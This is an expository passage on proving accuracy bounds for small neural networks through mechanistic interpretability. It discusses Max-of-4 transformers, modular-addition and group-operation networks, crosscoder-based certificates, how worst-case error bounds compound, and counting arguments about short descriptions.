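| Sub-cubic | 6,301 | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 6,301 | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, short form of QK | 6,301 | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, short form of direct path | 6,301 | 2²¹ | 63.3% | 2¹³ |
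| Sub-cubic, short form of both | 6,301 | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |

The max row-diff trick accounts for much of the accuracy in the last three rows. When the team limited the leftovers using singular values alone, the bound with the short form of QK fell from 67.5% to 28.4%. With the short form of the direct path, the bound fell from 63.3% to about 0.0003%, or 57 of 16.8 million inputs.

The last three proofs in the table are shorter than the plain sub-cubic proof only in the sense that their number of operations grows more slowly as networks get larger. At this size they take as many operations or more, and they guarantee less. With 64 numbers and a width of 32, 64 × 32² is only half of 64² × 32, and the extra bookkeeping easily uses up the difference. For Max-of-4 alone, the only reason to prefer them would be as practice for larger networks.

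### The part that never shrank

All 100 sub-cubic strategies multiply out the OV table in full, so none of them proves a bound for the whole network in as few operations as it has weights. The proof for the direct path alone does, using about 4,096 operations for the 4,096 weights in its two matrices. The strictest strategies also handle the QK path with similarly few operations, but the bound then falls to around 30%.

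The OV table is harder to bound than the QK table because it does a different job. It has to give each of the 64 numbers its own highest entry, which no single list of 64 scores can describe. It also has to pass 64 numbers through a width of 32, which is too narrow for a perfect copying table, with equal entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The network instead learns a table in which the diagonal entry is usually the largest. Gross and colleagues don't have a good explanation of how the weights produce this, which they say is partly why they couldn't bound the table with little compute unless they multiplied it out. They thought a more elaborate geometric method might work, and were still analyzing it when they published.

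Copying is about the simplest thing an attention layer does, but it was the part for which a team that otherwise understood the network well found no shortcut. This is weak evidence that shortcuts may also be hard to find in larger networks.

### Does a shorter proof mean more understanding?

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding goes into a proof by its unexplained dimensionality, the number of values someone would still have to measure to know the network's behavior fully, assuming the proof's structural claims are correct. Brute force assumes no structure and treats the network as an unknown function from 64⁴ inputs to 64 scores each, so it leaves 64⁵, or 2³⁰, values unknown. The cubic proof takes the three paths as given and leaves only the 12,800 entries of the five tables unknown. This is in line with the published figure of 2¹⁴, which the team rounded to a power of two.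 Treating the QK table as a single list of scores leaves even fewer entries unknown.

Across the strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, a correlation the team calls "suggestive". The evidence is limited, partly because some correlation is built in. A checker has to deal with every unexplained value at least once, so a proof can't be much shorter than its unexplained dimensionality. Brute force is also an outlier on both measures, while the other proofs in the table have between 2¹² and 2¹⁴ unexplained dimensions. Within that range the relation can reverse. For example, the short form of QK leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the plain sub-cubic proof but takes about twice as many operations.

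Across all strategies, more understanding goes with lower guaranteed accuracy. Gross and colleagues explain this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Understanding allows more compression, which usually loosens the bound, but among proofs of similar length, those that use more understanding give tighter bounds. The mean+diff comparison fits this explanation, since knowing that the last number hardly matters doubles the bound with no extra computation.

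A more convincing test keeps the proof strategy fixed and varies the network. The short form of QK treats the table as a single piece, which is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, as measured by the ratio of the first singular value to the second. If a bound reflects how faithfully a proof describes a network, networks with a higher ratio should get tighter bounds from the same strategy, and they do. The trend is clearest for the strategies that use singular values to bound the leftovers, where a straight-line fit accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness.

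The effect is modest. The ratio averages 620 with a standard deviation of 130, and on the fitted line a network one standard deviation above the average gets a bound about 2.6 points tighter.

The researchers interpreted one network in detail and designed their proof strategies while looking at its tables. With mean+diff and one of the short forms of QK, that network gets a bound of 78.4%, while the average over all 151 networks is 66.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Its bound is unusually high, and some of the tightness may come from choices that suited that network in particular.

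## What happens when the network has nonlinear layers?

The proofs for Max-of-4 split the network's output into paths, and a checker multiplies each path out into a table. This works because those networks do almost nothing except multiply and add. Most transformers also have MLP layers, which don't split up in the same way.

An MLP layer multiplies its list of input values by a matrix, which gives one number per neuron. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number separately and multiplies the results by another matrix to produce its output. In the networks below, the nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

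### Why the tables stop working

Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each either 1 or −1, and applies ReLU. Its output is 2 if both inputs are 1, and 0 in the other three cases. If the output were the sum of two table entries, one from each input's table, the outputs for the two cases where the inputs agree would have the same total as the outputs for the two cases where they differ, because each total would include every table entry once. Here the totals are 2 and 0, so no pair of tables can reproduce this neuron, and the checker needs an entry for every combination of inputs.

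A checker can still tabulate what each input sends to each neuron and what each neuron sends to each possible answer, but it can't multiply the two tables together in advance because the ReLU comes between them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the extra work by comparing deep networks with and without nonlinear steps. For example, ten 100 × 100 matrices applied one after another multiply out to a single matrix with 10,000 entries. With a ReLU after each matrix, all 100,000 original entries can affect the output.

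Earlier researchers often described an MLP layer's inputs and outputs, then ran the layer on every input to confirm that it maps one to the other, which in a proof is brute force.

### Modular addition as an integral

Yip and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, a task with 3,481 possible inputs. The MLP layer has 512 neurons. They fixed the attention weights at one half so that the ReLU is the only nonlinear step. The trained networks give the correct output for every input.

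These networks place each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, at several frequencies. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle ωa, where ω is 2πk/59. The network the team studied most closely uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For the right answer c, ω(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so a network can find the answer by giving each c a score that grows with cos(ω(a + b − c)).

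Other researchers had already found that networks of this kind compute roughly such a score, multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. They called the method the "pizza" algorithm and confirmed the MLP layer's role in it by running every input. Yip and colleagues worked out how the neurons perform that role.

Nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase φ, an offset on the circle. Apart from a scale that depends on a − b, it receives cos(s + φ), where s is ω(a + b)/2. Its weight toward answer c is close to cos(ωc + 2φ), so the output phase is almost exactly double the input phase. Adding up the neurons of one frequency gives

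Σᵢ wᵢ · ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)) · cos(ωc + 2φᵢ)

where wᵢ is the neuron's overall weight. This sum has the form of a standard way to estimate the area under a curve, by filling it with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with width wᵢ and the curve's height at φᵢ. With more and more neurons spread around the circle, the sum approaches an integral whose value is known exactly:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(ω(a + b − c))

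To see why, we can replace φ with θ = s + φ. This moves the input out of the ReLU, which now contains only cos θ, and the other factor becomes cos(ω(c − a − b) + 2θ). The substitution also changes where the integral starts, but this doesn't affect its value because the integral goes around a full circle. Expanding the cosine gives two terms. The first is cos(ω(a + b − c)) times a constant, the integral of ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ, which is ⅔. The second integrates to zero because it takes opposite values at θ and −θ.

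This one number therefore covers all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c. Gross, who worked on the paper, said on Filan's podcast, AXRP, that the proof requires only that the number be positive, and that the argument is largely the same for any nonlinear function.

### What the checker can guarantee about the integral

A real network has a finite number of neurons, so the checker has to bound the gap between the sum and the integral. The curve's slope is never more than 2, whatever a, b and c are. So within each rectangle, the curve differs from its height at φᵢ by at most twice the distance from φᵢ. Adding up these bounds takes one pass through the neurons, and the total holds for every input. The checker then adds an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases.

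Yip and colleagues apply this bound to the |x|/2 part of ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear, so a checker can put it into pairwise tables, as in Max-of-4. The errors below are relative to the average size of the integral, so guessing zero for the integral would give an error of 100%.

| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
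| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The time for this check grows with the number of neurons (512) plus the number of possible values (59). Running all 3,481 inputs through the layer's first matrix alone takes about 228 million multiplications.

The limits are 10 to 17 times larger than the actual errors. Gross told Filan that his team knows which points on the circle the network uses, but not why those points give such a good approximation. Rectangles that are too tall in some places make up for rectangles that are too short in others. The proof can't use this cancellation, because the team has no short argument that it occurs.

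Yip and colleagues check only the step that others had treated as a black box, and the computation this takes is in line with the N + P target. They haven't proved a bound on the network's accuracy. Their check starts from a list of phases and widths, so a full proof would also have to confirm, with little computation, that the weights match this list. It would also have to bound several smaller contributions, such as the part of the signal that bypasses the MLP layer. They leave both tasks to future work.

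The analysis also led to a discovery about the network, and the Max-of-4 proofs had produced nothing comparable. In the pizza algorithm, the score includes the factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs of numbers, so the right answer should barely stand out for those pairs. But the formula fits the network's actual scores better without this factor (R² of 0.98, against 0.86 with it). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker signal in each neuron at twice its main frequency. This signal adds to the right answer's score in exactly the cases where the main signal fades.

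The team repeated the analysis on 151 networks trained from different random starts. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides, as the account requires. These 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total, and the actual errors were under 10% for 82% of the frequencies. For that 82%, the typical guaranteed limit on the error was about 47% of the integral's average size.

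### A better account of group operations

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set in which every step can be undone. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies a more complicated one, doing one reordering of five objects after another. The network receives two reorderings, x and y, and has to output the single reordering z that has the same effect as doing both. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Each neuron adds a number for x to a number for y, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by a weight for each possible z.

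Stander and colleagues had earlier noticed that each neuron in these networks receives nearly the same number for every reordering in certain sets, such as all those that move object 2 to place 4. A checker could therefore test one reordering from each set. But they didn't specify what the numbers should be or how the neurons' outputs combine, so the checker has to make worst-case assumptions about both. Wu and colleagues wrote such a checker, and it could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network they tried.

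Five points can be spaced evenly on a sphere in four-dimensional space so that each reordering of the five objects corresponds to a movement of the sphere that makes the points trade places. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of points (b, b′). A neuron's input from x depends on b, its input from y depends on b′, and its weight for z depends on both.

Changing x or y only reorders the points, and the network adds up all 25 pairs, so the terms can be put back in a fixed order without changing the sum. After this reordering, x and y are no longer inside the ReLU and appear only together with z. This is the same argument as the shift around the circle, with a sum in place of the integral. If a network followed the account exactly, its scores for one input would be a rearrangement of its scores for any other, and a checker could confirm its accuracy with a single forward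 pass.

Trained networks follow the account only approximately, so the proof has two parts. The checker builds an idealized network from a list of which points each neuron uses, and finds the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. For each input, it then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized ones. The checker counts an input as correct if the margin is larger than this bound.

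With m neurons and a group of G elements, brute force takes about m × G³ operations and this proof takes about m × G². The network has about 3 × m × G weights, so the proof is equivalent to about 40 passes through them, ignoring constant factors, while brute force makes 14,400. Constant factors matter a lot at this size, though. When the team measured running time, the proof was only about three times faster, taking 0.75 seconds against 2.20 for brute force. Gross told Filan that "essentially all" of the work in such proofs goes into error terms. The idealized network has few numbers and takes little computation to check, but bounding its distance from the real network takes the equivalent of several forward passes.

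Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, for which the proof guarantees an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee is at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for about half. The networks answer essentially every input correctly, so the low guarantees are due to the proof's limitations.

When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks depart from their account. Some lack neurons for certain pairs of points, so reordering the sum no longer works. In others, a quantity that should be the same for all 25 pairs varies. Excluding both kinds, which make up 45% of the networks, raises the average guarantee to 91.7%. The researchers found these gaps because the proofs failed. All 100 networks had the properties described in the earlier accounts, so checking for those properties couldn't have revealed the gaps.

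Although the running times of the two accounts' checkers grow at the same rate, one checker guarantees correct answers on half the inputs on average and the other on none. This supports the idea that, at a given proof length, a better explanation yields a tighter bound. However, a bound of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal account into a checker involves choices, and that some of their worst-case assumptions for the older account may have been unnecessarily pessimistic.

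Unlike the proofs, the newer account also explains why these networks learn one of their two four-dimensional ways of representing the reorderings far more often than the other. The common one needs five points, and so 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten points and 100 neurons.

### Learned features instead of inputs

For each of these proofs, researchers first worked out the mathematics of one task by hand. Yip and colleagues call their approach highly labor-intensive and say it needs automated tools before it can have any practical use. *Interactions between crosscoder features* explores one way to automate it. The method starts with a crosscoder, which people can train on any network, and uses the same procedure each time to turn the crosscoder into a proof.

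For each token, a crosscoder reads the network's internal values at many layers and produces a single list, u, of feature strengths. It keeps only the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A separate decoding matrix Dₗ for each layer then reconstructs the values aₗ at that layer:

aₗ ≈ Dₗ u

Every layer uses the same list u. A sparse autoencoder, the more common tool, handles one layer at a time, so its features don't describe how one layer leads to the next.

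The proof takes u as given, so a bad choice of u can loosen the bound but can't make it invalid, and the computation used to find u doesn't count toward the proof's length.

In the simplified setting that the team uses for the proof, the loss on a data point is the distance between the network's final values, a_N, and the correct ones, y. This distance can't be longer than a detour through the reconstruction:

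‖a_N − y‖ ≤ ‖a_N − D_N u‖ + ‖D_N u − y‖

The checker can compute the last term directly from u. For the other term, it works through the network layer by layer. If the reconstruction is off by at most εₗ₋₁ before layer l, then after the layer it is off by at most

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu‖

where fₗ is the function that layer l computes and Kₗ is the most it can stretch a difference between two inputs. Errors from early layers are therefore multiplied by the K of every later layer. The term on the right is the new error: the difference between what the layer does to the reconstruction before it and the reconstruction after it.

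The team divides the new error into two parts, using a function gᵥ that estimates what feature v contributes on its own:

‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Σᵥ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + ‖Σᵥ gᵥ(uᵥ) − Dₗu‖

The part on the right involves one feature at a time, so a checker can work out most of it in advance. The part on the left exists because features interact inside the layer, and the team uses it to measure how strongly they do.

For an MLP layer, the team approximates each neuron's output using only its dominant feature, the one that contributes most to its input. Suppose a neuron receives 5 from one feature, −1 from another and 0.5 from a third. Its true output is ReLU(4.5) = 4.5, while the dominant feature alone would give 5, so the error is 0.5. The checker can bound this error by the sum of the sizes of the smaller contributions, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, without working out how they combine. It multiplies this bound by the size of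 the neuron's output weights and adds the results across neurons. The total bound is tight only if one feature dominates in most neurons.

### How far one feature can stand for the rest

The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. The crosscoder has 1,536 features, twice the length of the model's activation vectors, and takes activations from 17 points in the model. With ordinary training, the dominant feature accounts for 30% of a neuron's input, measured by absolute value. The rest goes into the error bound.

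The team then trained with a penalty on every contribution except the dominant one. This raised the dominant feature's share from 30% to 60% with essentially no loss of reconstruction accuracy. A stronger penalty raised the share to 92% but increased the reconstruction error by about 25%.

To test whether the dominant feature is enough on its own, the team removed all the others at every neuron in the second layer's MLP and measured how much of the model's performance survived. With the penalty, the dominant feature alone kept 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovers, compared with 10% without it. Strengthening the penalty further made the full reconstruction recover less performance. At five times the strength, it recovered only about half as much as the reconstruction trained without a penalty.

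The team reports that the resulting bound is non-vacuous for a single MLP layer. They don't have a non-vacuous bound for the whole model and don't expect the present method to give one. The explicit formula covers only MLP layers. For attention, the team has a partial decomposition in which only a few pairs of features interact strongly, and they haven't analyzed the model's normalization steps in detail. A proof for the whole model also has to cover every layer, and the reconstruction gets worse with depth. It recovers over 90% of the performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

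The measurements also fall short of a proof because the team picks the dominant feature anew for each token at each neuron. This gives a higher share than one fixed choice would, but it requires looking at every data point, which a compact proof has to avoid. The team thinks it may be possible to extend the proof to cover this, because the same features tend to dominate the same neurons on different data points.

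The trade-off between the dominant feature's share and the reconstruction error looks much the same across Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 1 billion weights. That range is a factor of about 70, which is less than two orders of magnitude, not the three that the paper claims. Even the largest of these models is far smaller than current frontier models, so the result is little evidence that the pattern holds there.

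The method also does badly on modular addition, the best-understood task here. When the team trained crosscoders on a network that performs it, the reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. Each neuron in that network has a sine and a cosine component, and the network needs both. The team works out, in theory, an extension that allows two dominant features per neuron, which would suit this case better.

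### When checking pairs costs less than running the data

With F features, checking every pair requires about F² forward passes, so it can take less compute than running the network on N data points only if F is below the square root of N. For 10 billion data points, that limit is 100,000 features.

The checker also does some work for each data point, such as confirming that u matches the input and comparing the reconstructed output with the right answer. Gross compared this work to running the data through about two layers of the model, which is 4% of a forward pass per data point in a 50-layer model. The table adds the two kinds of work for 10 billion data points in the 50-layer model, measured in forward passes.

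| Features | Pair checks | Work on the data | Total | Compared with brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁸ | 20 times shorter |
| 100,000 | 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁸ | 1.04 × 10¹⁰ | 4% longer |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹² | 4 × 10⁸ | 10¹² | 100 times longer |

With 10,000 features, most of the remaining computation comes from the data, so using fewer features would reduce the total only slightly. The total can't fall by more than a factor of 25 in this model. The TinyStories model has only four layers, so by Gross's estimate a crosscoder proof about it would be at least half as long as a brute-force proof, however few features it used.

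On AXRP, Filan objected to the amount of compute needed for F² checks, where F is the number of features in the dictionary. Even if a dictionary had only as many features as the layer has dimensions, he said, F² would be about the number of weights in an MLP layer. Real dictionaries are larger, so F² is more like the number of weights in many layers, and he thought the checks would therefore take close to as much compute as running the whole dataset. Gross replied that F² should be compared with the number of weights multiplied by the size of the dataset. Filan then realized that he had pictured the checker repeating the F² checks for every data point, when it makes them only once.

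Developers tend to increase the amount of training text roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If F² is comparable to the number of weights, it is also comparable to the number of data points, and the proof may save no computation. Gross and Filan tried to work out whether F² or the number of data points was larger, but left it as an exercise for the listeners.

Filan's simplified network has L layers of width d, so it has about L × d² weights. If the dictionary has k times as many features as the layer has dimensions, F² is k² × d². With the usual 20 tokens of training text per weight, N is 20 × L × d². By this rough estimate, the pair checks take fewer forward passes than running the text if k² is less than 20 × L. For 50 layers, k has to be below about 32.

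The crosscoders in the experiments are two to eight times as wide as the model, well inside this limit. At eight times the width, the pair checks in a 50-layer model would take about 6% as many forward passes as running the text. But dictionaries of this size leave errors too large for a useful bound. The team that ran the crosscoder experiments expects that tightening the bound will generally make the proof longer, which would offset some of the reduction in computation. Gross told Filan that he would like a plot of the crosscoder's reconstruction error against proof length, which would show how much each extra feature improves accuracy and lengthens the proof.

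## Why do the shortest proofs give loose bounds?

The accuracy guaranteed for the Max-of-4 networks falls as the proofs get shorter, although the networks stay the same. A shorter proof examines less of the network, so the checker has to assume the worst case for the rest.

Researchers who test an explanation by experiment also remove the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. They set those parts to zero, to their average values or to values from another input, and check whether the network still works. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as the same kind of test with the most harmful values possible, which they call "pessimal ablation". Gross told Filan he thought the Max-of-4 networks become slightly more accurate when he replaces the QK table with its largest piece, so by the usual experimental standard the rest of the table does nothing. But a proof has to allow for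 the rest doing as much harm as numbers of that size could.

### How worst cases multiply

Suppose a leftover part of a network adds up 1,024 numbers, each of which is 1 or −1. If the signs are random, most of the numbers cancel and the total is typically about 32 in magnitude, the square root of 1,024. If all the signs agree, the magnitude is 1,024. A checker that uses only the sizes of the numbers has to allow for a total of 1,024, which is 32 times the typical magnitude.

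A checker can compute a single sum by adding its terms. Matrix products are harder because they have far more terms to add than the matrices have entries. Two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices of random signs have about 2 million entries between them. Their product has about a million entries, each a sum of 1,024 terms, so computing it directly takes more than a billion multiplications. If the checker only has time to read the 2 million signs, it may have to accept 1,024 as the limit on every entry of the product, although the largest would be around 160.

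Multiplying by another matrix of random signs repeats the loss, because the checker has to start from the limit it already has.

| Matrix products | Typical entry | Largest possible entry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 2 | 1,024 | about 1 million | 1,024 |
| 3 | about 33,000 | about 1 billion | about 33,000 |

A deeper network has more products in a row, so it gives worst cases more chances to compound.

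### The leftovers in the attention scores

The QK table of a Max-of-4 network is the product of four matrices: the embedding table that turns numbers into lists of 32 values, the query matrix, the key matrix, and the embedding table again. The finished table is very simple, since its first singular value is about 620 times its second. But a checker that avoids the multiplication has only the four factors, and none of them is as simple as their product.

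Gross and colleagues split each factor into main pieces and a leftover. The embedding table has two main pieces at each end of the product, and the query and key matrices have one each. With the leftovers, this gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations to multiply and add up. In 35 of them, at least one factor is a column of numbers times a row, so the product takes little compute to calculate exactly. The last combination is the product of the four leftovers, whose entries have no obvious pattern and are spread roughly like a bell curve.

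The proof depends on how much the product of the leftovers can change the difference between two attention scores in the same row. The true maximum change is about 2, averaged over the 151 networks. The scores of neighboring numbers differ by about 7 before the network divides them by √32, which gives the earlier figure of 1.24. The leftovers can therefore change the difference by less than a third of that gap, which does little harm.

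A checker that doesn't look at the full matrix product gets much larger upper bounds. One way to get them uses the largest singular value of the matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. The difference between two entries in the same row is at most √2 times this value.

| How the checker limits the leftovers | Limit on the score difference | In steps between neighboring numbers |
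|---|---|---|
| Multiply them out and read the entries | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them out and use the largest singular value | 11.8 | 1.7 |
| Use the largest singular value of each factor | 46.8 | 6.7 |

The limit rises from 2.0 to 11.8 because a singular value covers every list of numbers, while the proof only needs to cover lists that compare two entries. It rises again to 46.8 because the four singular values are multiplied together, and the matrices could reach that product only if the direction each one stretches most lined up exactly with the direction the next one stretches most. There is no evidence that the leftovers line up this way, but the checker hasn't ruled it out.

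The sub-cubic proof counts an input as wrong if one of its smaller numbers is too close to the maximum. By a rough calculation, about 88% of inputs qualify for a check when the required gap is 3. If the checker has to allow for an error of nearly seven steps, the gap has to grow to about 10, and only about 55% qualify. The rest count as wrong without being checked, which lowers the accuracy the proof can guarantee.

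The proofs themselves lose a similar amount of accuracy. The proof that uses the short form of QK guarantees 67.5% accuracy when the checker has enough compute to multiply a 64 × 32 matrix by a 32 × 32 one. If the checker has to bound the leftovers of the four factors without multiplying them out, the guarantee drops to 31.6%. Both proofs use the same explanation of how the network attends to larger numbers, so the 36-point drop comes from using less compute to confirm that everything outside the explanation is small.

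### Why it is hard to prove that nothing is there

Filan asked Gross what was wrong with simply multiplying the matrices, and Gross agreed that it isn't that bad, even in large networks. For Max-of-4, it takes about 262,000 multiplications, and randomized checks can confirm a product with less computation if we accept a small chance of error. The main problem is the nonlinear steps between the matrices, which prevent us from simply multiplying them together. Gross agreed with Filan that considering all the ways those steps might interact basically amounts to running every input.

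The checker therefore needs a short argument that the leftovers don't line up. In the example with 1,024 signs, a check that reads only sizes can't give a limit below 1,024, because some arrangement of signs reaches it. Proving a lower limit requires some fact about the signs. A pattern in the signs may lead to a short proof, but without a pattern there may be no short proof, even though almost every random arrangement is harmless.

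Gross gave Filan an example from geometry. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. To confirm this for a particular set, the checker has to compare the directions in pairs. Gross said that doing this faster for arbitrary directions would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the Max-of-K work but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the difficulty of proving such guarantees to that of well-known unsolved problems in mathematics. For example, the digits of π look random, and mathematicians expect a tenth of them to be 0, but nobody has proved it.

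ARC's other example comes from an image-recognition network in which one curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one. The weights between them show plainly how the later neuron could work, but a proof about that neuron must also establish that no third neuron cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume that there is no such neuron unless somebody finds one. A proof can't rest on that assumption, so it has to bound every interaction in the network, including those unrelated to the behavior in question.

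Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short description of why small errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, a better explanation of what the network does wouldn't remove the problem.

### Are the leftovers really random?

Calling the leftovers "noise" suggests that they would do no more harm than random numbers with similar statistics. When a reader asked whether the team had tested this by substituting such numbers, the team said that the noise bound for their own network was about four standard deviations worse than for the random replacements.

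A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, so this network's leftovers have some structure. The team thinks the training data is probably the cause. The largest of four randomly drawn numbers is usually large, so the network trains on many more large maximums than small ones.

The team also had what they called very preliminary evidence from modular addition. When they replaced the supposed noise with random numbers, the bounds got much worse as the explanations got shorter, much as they do in proofs. If the noise had been irrelevant, replacing it should have done little damage. The team concluded that only a narrow range of explanations leave out noise that is truly structureless but that nobody can prove harmless. In many other cases, the explanation is probably missing something that matters.

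Some of the looseness in a bound comes from the strictness of proof, and understanding the network's method better would not remove it. Some also comes from a gap in the explanation, which more research could fill. The random replacement test helps to tell them apart, but the evidence from it is limited to one Max-of-4 network and some early work on modular addition.

### Why more understanding goes with worse bounds

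In the Max-of-4 results, more understanding of the network goes with looser bounds overall but tighter bounds among proofs of similar length. This Simpson's paradox comes from the order in which Gross and colleagues worked. Gross told Filan that he first chose a length for a proof and then looked for how much of the network's behavior he could capture within it. The researchers needed to understand more about the network only when they chose a shorter length, and shortening a proof loosens its bound at any given level of understanding.

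Hospitals can show the same effect. A hospital that treats the most serious cases may have more deaths than its neighbors even if its doctors are better, so a fair comparison of doctors has to use patients who were equally ill. Comparing explanations similarly requires proofs of equal length.

When Gross and colleagues trained 604 more networks on longer inputs and larger numbers, those whose QK table is closer to a single piece still tended to get tighter bounds from the same strategy. The relationship weakened as inputs got longer. A straight-line fit explained 41% of the variation in tightness for inputs of four numbers, 37% for five, 23% for ten and 22% for twenty. How well the explanation fits the QK table is therefore one of several influences on the bound.

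A bound is a usable grade for an explanation only if it is reported with the length of the proof. A bound of 70% from a short proof can reflect more understanding than a bound of 95% from a longer one. Taking length into account also rules out a trivial explanation that can pass other tests. In causal scrubbing, an established test of explanations, researchers randomize the parts of the network that are unimportant according to the explanation and check whether the behavior survives. Gross pointed out to Filan that "the whole network" is a perfect explanation by this standard, because it leaves nothing to randomize, but as a proof it would be no shorter than brute force.

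Gross said current interpretability is "horrible" by the standard of proofs. He expected that most explanations more complicated than "the network treats these cases the same" would destroy the bound. But he thought the field was doing decently at discovering meaningful structure in networks, which doesn't require a guarantee.

Gross and colleagues treat weak bounds as a sign of gaps in understanding and expect the bounds to improve as interpretability matures. Gross's experience with modular addition supports this, because whenever he got stuck while shortening the proof, he found something he hadn't understood. But when the bound dropped from 67.5% to 31.6%, the explanation of the network's method stayed the same. A weak bound can mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or that no one has found a way to show with little computation that what it leaves out is harmless.

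### Retraining the network

If the leftovers do nothing useful, developers could train the network a little further with a penalty that pushes them toward zero, so the checker would have less to allow for. The proof would apply only to the retrained network, so people who wanted the guarantee would have to use that version and accept any loss of performance. In early 2025, Gross told Filan that he was advising projects trying this, but he gave no results. The closest measured result comes from the crosscoder experiments, where a moderate penalty did very little harm, but it changed the crosscoder, not the language model.

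Retraining can only remove leftovers that the network doesn't use for something else. In Max-of-4, the query and key matrices serve only the attention scores, so a penalty could shrink their leftovers without directly affecting how the network copies numbers. But the OV path also uses the embedding table. The parts of the table that are noise for the attention scores help the network tell 64 numbers apart when it copies one to the output, so setting them to zero would damage the copying. Gross expects this kind of noise, which comes from the network's other functions, to be the harder problem.

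### Arranging the weights systematically

For noise that can't be removed, Gross suggested replacing random-looking weights with weights that follow a rule. The rule would provide the short argument that random weights lack.

A classic mathematical construction shows how this could work. It starts with a table that contains a single 1. Each round arranges four copies of the current table in a square and flips the signs in the bottom-right copy. After ten rounds, the table has 1,024 rows of 1,024 entries, and any two different rows are perpendicular because each round preserves that property. The checker can confirm this for a given table by comparing about a million entries with the rule, whereas comparing every pair of rows would take more than 500 million multiplications.

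A network is harder to handle than the example. A space with 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 perpendicular directions, and networks often use more directions than they have dimensions, as Max-of-4 does when it represents 64 numbers with 32 values. Some directions must then overlap, and the rule would have to keep the overlap small and predictable. Training would also have to keep the weights consistent with the rule while the network learned its task. Gross proposed this idea without reporting a test of it, though he had seen no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up in this way.

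### Giving up proof

ARC prefers heuristic estimates, which assume that the leftovers have no structure until someone points some out. It reports that its estimates for the Max-of-K model are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are. But the estimates come with no guarantee, and the test with random replacements found structure in the leftovers of a Max-of-4 network.

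## Does every network have a short certificate?

For Max-of-4, a checker can always multiply out the leftovers. It can't do this for networks with nonlinear layers, and perhaps some networks have no short certificate at all. A counting argument shows that almost no function has a short description, but this has little bearing on networks. The limits that do apply to them come from other parts of the theory of computation.

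### Most functions have no short description

There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions that take n bits and return yes or no, because there are 2ⁿ inputs and a function can return either value for each one.

A description is a string of bits, such as a program, that picks out one function. There are 2ᵏ strings of length k, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ˢ = 2^(s+1) − 1 strings with at most s bits. Each string describes at most one function, so the share of functions with a description of at most s bits is less than 2^(s+1) divided by 2^(2ⁿ).

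A Boolean function of n = 24 bits has 16,777,216 possible inputs, as many as Max-of-4, so its truth table is 16,777,216 bits long. Fewer than one such function in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than its table. Fewer than one in 10³⁰⁰ has a description at least 1,000 bits shorter, a saving of 0.006%.

Claude Shannon applied the same count to electrical circuits in 1949 and found that almost every yes/no function of n bits needs a circuit with on the order of 2ⁿ/n components, which is about 700,000 for n = 24. The modern form of the idea is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A random truth table has a Kolmogorov complexity about equal to its length.

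### Networks are already among the exceptions

A Max-of-4 network has 8,320 weights of 32 bits each, or 266,240 bits in total. Its truth table has 16.8 million answers of 6 bits each, or about 100 million bits, which is 378 times as long as the weights that determine it. Every function that a network of this size can compute is therefore one of the rare compressible ones, so the counting argument, which describes typical functions, doesn't apply to it. The same is true of any network whose weights take up less space than its truth table, which includes every language model.

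A counting argument limits how much shorter than the weights a certificate can be. If a network stores a million unrelated facts, no description of the network can be much shorter than the facts. But checking a proof as long as the weights can still take far less computation than running the network on every input.

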